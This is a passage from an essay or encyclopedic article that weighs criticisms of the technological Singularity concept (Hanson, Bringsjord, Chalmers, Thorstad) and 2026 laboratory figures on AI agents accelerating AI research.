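In a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, Hanson tried to define "singularity" without requiring anything infinite. He used the term for an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by uneven and very rapid change. By this definition there have already been several, including the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the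 industrial age. Growth sped up about 280-fold with farming and a further 60-fold with industry. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

The trilemma's author compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "glory" means "a nice knock-down argument" because he has decided that it does. If by "Singularity" Hanson means a departure from earlier trends, he could call it that.

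The comparison to Humpty Dumpty is a little unfair, because he explained his private meaning only after he had confused Alice, whereas Hanson says what he means and then keeps to it, as physicists do with "work". It is also odd to complain that nobody defines the term precisely and then object when somebody does. Hanson's definition is an improvement in some ways, since economists can estimate doubling times and nothing in the definition is unknowable.

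But the word keeps its old associations, so a reader who learns that there have already been singularities may think Vinge's has good precedents. Farming and industry are precedents only for faster growth, and the figure for hunter-gatherers depends on rough guesses about Stone Age populations. Hanson would probably have done better to choose another term, although having too many meanings doesn't make the word meaningless.

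A better argument for dropping the concept is that decisions don't require it, even if it is coherent. In 1993 the Swedish physiologist Germund Hesslow argued that medicine mostly does not need the concept of disease. A doctor deciding whether to give growth hormone to a short child needs to know what the hormone will do for the child, and gains nothing useful by deciding whether shortness is a disease. Similarly, a government deciding whether to restrict a new AI system needs to know what the system can do and how soon a better one will follow. Once officials know that, asking whether it amounts to the Singularity doesn't help them.

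I find this argument persuasive when it comes to decisions. It supports keeping the word "Singularity" out of premises and laws, though people may still want it in book titles and library catalogues, just as doctors find "disease" useful for organising a textbook.

### Belief without evidence

Other critics object to how people come to believe in the Singularity. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue that believers are fideists, meaning people who think one ought to believe something despite having no evidence for it, or even because the evidence is against it. Their argument has six steps:

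1. The claim that the Singularity will come within a century or so is "weighty and unseen": it concerns an event of enormous importance that nobody has observed.
2. People can base belief in such a claim on deductive argument (rationalism), on direct perception of the thing itself (empiricism), or on neither (fideism).
3. The deductive arguments for the Singularity fail.
4. Nobody has perceived the Singularity, and what people do perceive counts against it, because a bright toddler uses language far better than any machine.
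5. So people who believe in the Singularity are fideists.
6. Fideism may be acceptable in religion, but not in science or engineering.

A longer version, with a third author, followed in 2012. It adds that the Singularity is remote in time, and it compares belief in it with belief in Christian miracles. Its conclusion is only about the believers and leaves open whether the Singularity will come.

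Step 2 leaves out the kind of reasoning that most forecasts use. Geologists expect a major earthquake in California within the next century. They can't observe it or prove that it will happen, but they infer it from the movement of the Earth's plates and the record of past earthquakes. Bringsjord and Bringsjord could count this as a moderate form of rationalism, which requires only an "evident" argument, not a proof. But then believers in the Singularity might have an evident argument too, and a critic would have to show that it is weak, not merely uncertain. The longer version's objection is that we cannot be certain there will ever be human-level AI, since human minds might perform computations that no ordinary computer can. That is true, but hardly any forecast about technology is certain.

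Selmer Bringsjord also argued that ordinary computers can never create a system of a higher computational class, so they can never create a superintelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence is not the same as computational class. If human minds are ordinary computations, so are the minds of mice. Intelligence can therefore range from a mouse's to Einstein's within one class, and nobody has shown that it can't go much higher.

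Vinge replied to the longer version. He thought pure deduction was of little use outside mathematics and noted that people can rarely run experiments on future technology, so they have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some of the people involved had a bit of faith, because without it entrepreneurs would fail less often but would also produce fewer innovations. This seems right about entrepreneurs, but the faith that motivates an inventor does not help anyone estimate whether the invention will succeed.

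Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* objected more simply that the critics, who promise to demolish the arguments for the Singularity, must know that its believers have arguments. Someone who believes something because of a bad argument is mistaken, they said, but isn't a fideist.

The observation in step 4 is also out of date. Machines can now converse on almost any subject, unlike a bright toddler. Anyone who counted the comparison with a toddler as evidence against the Singularity in 2011 should count this change as evidence for it, though perhaps not very strong evidence. The 2012 version proposed another test, in which a machine would write a program from a mathematical description of a simple function. Vinge thought this sounded feasible even with 2012 computers, and AI systems now do it routinely. So observations can support or weaken the prediction,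 although some people may believe it without looking at them.

### The rapture of the nerds

Critics more often make the charge of faith by comparing the Singularity to religious belief. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* calls the Singularity a rapture for nerds. Many American evangelicals believe that in the rapture Christ will take believers up to heaven before the disasters of the last days. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) compares Kurzweil to Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller suggested that the end would come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948.

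In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argues that people in Western countries expect transcendent machines and uploaded minds because Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of the world pervade their culture. He notes that people in Japan commonly think about robots and AI differently. The philosopher John Gray sees Kurzweil's Singularity as an old religious hope in scientific form. In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), he places Kurzweil among people who looked to science for an escape from death, including the Victorians who tried to collect messages from the dead.

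A prediction can resemble a religious belief and still be true. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the biblical creation. Hoyle was right about the resemblance, but astronomers came to accept the theory because they found the radiation it predicted.

Some defenders' views also resemble religion more closely than others do. Kurzweil expects an end to ageing and perhaps to death. Vinge thought humanity might not survive, and he did not suggest anything believers could do to be saved.

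The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) suggests a friendlier way to treat the idea as religious. Its writer thinks that asking whether Kurzweil's picture is accurate misunderstands prophecy, which shows what its makers really think about human beings. People can read his books that way, but Kurzweil makes dated forecasts and has bet money on one of them, so he is plainly also asking people to judge whether he is right.

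Part of the charge remains even if resemblance has no bearing on whether the belief is true. If Geraci is right about what causes the belief, its popularity is not evidence for it, because it would be popular whether or not it was true. People who badly want something to happen also often judge the evidence for it poorly. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes a 2001 document in which the young Yudkowsky made reaching the Singularity as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life". Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and hopes to live indefinitely, will be 97 in 2045, so he has an interest in an early date.

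This suspicion can be tested. If hope determines the dates, forecasters should tend to put human-level AI shortly before they expect to die, so older forecasters should give earlier dates. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a collection of past predictions and did not find it. They found instead that many forecasters in every period put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which is a different reason to doubt the forecasts but doesn't suggest a wish for immortality.

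In a 2007 paper, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized a pattern of argument he called "if and then". A writer begins with a remote possibility, such as "if we could link brains directly to computers", then asks what we must do about the consequences. By the end of the sentence, the possibility seems like something that will happen, and people spend time on it instead of on present problems. In 2008 Nordmann made a similar criticism of the Singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*.

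Nordmann is right that people often treat a possible singularity as a certain one. Chalmers treats it as only a possibility and still thinks it deserves some attention. He argues that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which leaves thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. This argument supports a field of a hundred people, but it would be a poor defence of a society that neglected everything else because it expected the Singularity.

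### The same questions under clearer names

Chalmers shows that someone can defend much of the idea without the parts that critics find obscure. His definition, as an intelligence explosion, includes no claim of unknowability, and his argument has three premises, each of which allows for defeaters such as a catastrophe:

1. There will be human-level AI within centuries.
2. If there is, AI above the human level will follow within decades.
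3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow within decades more.

David Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected his conclusion to say which premise was false. This worked only partly. Of the 26 articles that responded to him, about seven rejected the singularity outright, and by his count only three of those dealt with his arguments in detail.

Even so, the premises made some disagreements much clearer. Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same increase in intelligence. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by about three points per decade, or 90 points in 300 years, which is far less than the difference between a mouse and a human. He also saw little reason to expect culture to make up the rest in that time. They were disagreeing about how fast intelligence would grow without AI, and they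 could have done so without using the word "singularity".

Breaking the claim into steps also lets people estimate its probability instead of demanding proof or taking it on faith. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, splits Vinge's claim into stages and asks how probable each one is. For example, someone who gives human-level AI this century a probability of 80%, rapid self-improvement after that 40%, and a complete transformation of the world after that 50% should give the whole sequence 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 16%. Another person might put self-improvement at 90% and arrive at 36%, and the two would then know which step to argue about.

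"Intelligence explosion" can't replace every use of "the Singularity", because it leaves out what Vinge said about understanding. Different claims need different names:

| Claim | Clearer name | What people could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Machines build better machines at an increasing pace | Intelligence explosion | How fast AI research goes with each generation of AI |
| Output grows many times faster than it ever has | Explosive economic growth | National statistics |
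| Forecasts fail at shorter and shorter distances | Prediction horizon | How accurate forecasts are one, five and ten years ahead |
| People can no longer follow the ideas that shape their world | Loss of understanding | How many important results experts can explain |

Writers on AI have largely made this change already. For example, Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptic's view of the current excitement, is about "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI.

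### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

In a 2024 critique, the philosopher Thorstad treats the intelligence explosion as an ordinary hypothesis with too little evidence behind it. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

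- Such growth would be extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find, as fish do in a pond once people have caught the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s less than one.
- A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest can't shrink at all, the program can become only ten times as fast.
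- Growth runs into physical limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and a chip can take only so much power before it overheats.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times from 1972 to 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

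Thorstad also finds the main opposing arguments too weak. Chalmers's argument requires that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent but could not have done what Turing did.

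Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence as dI/dt = O/R, where I is its intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it and R is the difficulty of improving it further. Suppose the system does this work itself, so that O = I. If R stays constant, I grows exponentially. If R falls as 1/I, then dI/dt = I², and I becomes infinite at a finite date. If R rises in proportion to I, I grows only linearly. How I grows therefore depends almost entirely on how R changes. Bostrom supports a falling R by supposing that computers have doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that capacity is not intelligence, and that the effort was not constant, because economists estimate that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

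That last figure is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, and 18 is roughly 1.14 multiplied by itself 21 times, so each doubling needed only about 14% more research than the one before. Suppose that AI does the research, each doubling of its abilities takes 14% more work than the last, and the first takes 12 months. If every doubling lets it do 50% more research per month, the second doubling takes 12 × 1.14/1.5, or about nine months, the third about seven, and progress accelerates. If every doubling brings only 5% more research, the second takes 13 months, the third 14, and progress slows. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of an explosion, including Davidson's, include this effect, but he thinks that even a small increase in difficulty becomes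 a heavy burden over many rounds.

A defender can also reply that even if bottlenecks limited AI research to ten times its current speed, research at that speed would make a decade's progress in a year.

Thorstad's argument about linear gains depends partly on the choice of scale, as Walsh said of intelligence in general. On the Elo scale, every 400 points multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every ten years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in that ratio against a fixed opponent. The choice of scale is also a problem for the concept's defenders. "A thousand times as intelligent" has no clear meaning until they say what they are measuring, so Thorstad is right to ask them for a measure.

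Thorstad has a strong case that nobody has shown an intelligence explosion to be likely, but his case that one is unlikely is weaker. The claim he disputes is also more extreme than Chalmers's conclusion, which allows decades for each step after human-level AI. Someone could accept all five of Thorstad's reasons and still expect steady progress to produce superintelligence this century.

### What the laboratories can measure

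The leading AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, which are much more relevant to the dispute than transistor counts. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

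OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. If they learned to hand over the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. A shift from writing code to monitoring could by itself more than double the success rate.

The 46% success rate doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Even if the agents did 46% of all the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research could be at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. Their real share of the work is presumably smaller, because the figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The agents also take time, and people have to check their work. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' poor judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

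The same article gives two figures for Anthropic. By the company's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To "lead" means to complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at results instead of activity and found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. But METR could not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic withheld from publication much of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to progress in research with vague goals.

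Google DeepMind's reports about its progress seem to conflict. According to the news site Decrypt, the company found no significant speed-up in its progress in October, although AI wrote most of its production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities in an interview published on 29 November.

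Both statements could be true. The News International describes self-improvement as AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models, and a company can rely heavily on such help without moving any faster. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Thorstad says, progress might have slowed without AI, and the help may only have kept it steady. Things may also have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have exaggerated. His remark contained no measurement that would let outsiders choose between these explanations.

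These figures show that machines now take part in designing better machines, which was only an idea when Good wrote. They also make it hard to argue that the intelligence explosion is an article of faith or a meaningless phrase, because METR's estimate could have come out at 1.0, which would have counted against it. They cannot show that anything will become unknowable, or that faster AI research will change the rest of the economy.

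They can't yet show that there is an explosion either, because one measurement of speed is little evidence of acceleration. If AI help makes progress 1.9 times as fast and that figure holds, AI will improve sooner than people expected but along the same kind of curve. An explosion requires each generation of AI to speed up the next by more than the previous one did. If METR repeats its assessment and finds progress at three times the historical rate, and later five times, Good's argument will look much stronger. Thorstad's will look much stronger if the rate falls back towards the historical one while AI does more and more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the use of agents, the number of experiments and the capabilities of the resulting models, and the company has asked other laboratories to publish similar indicators. A series covering several generations of models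 would be better evidence than any of the declarations of 2026.
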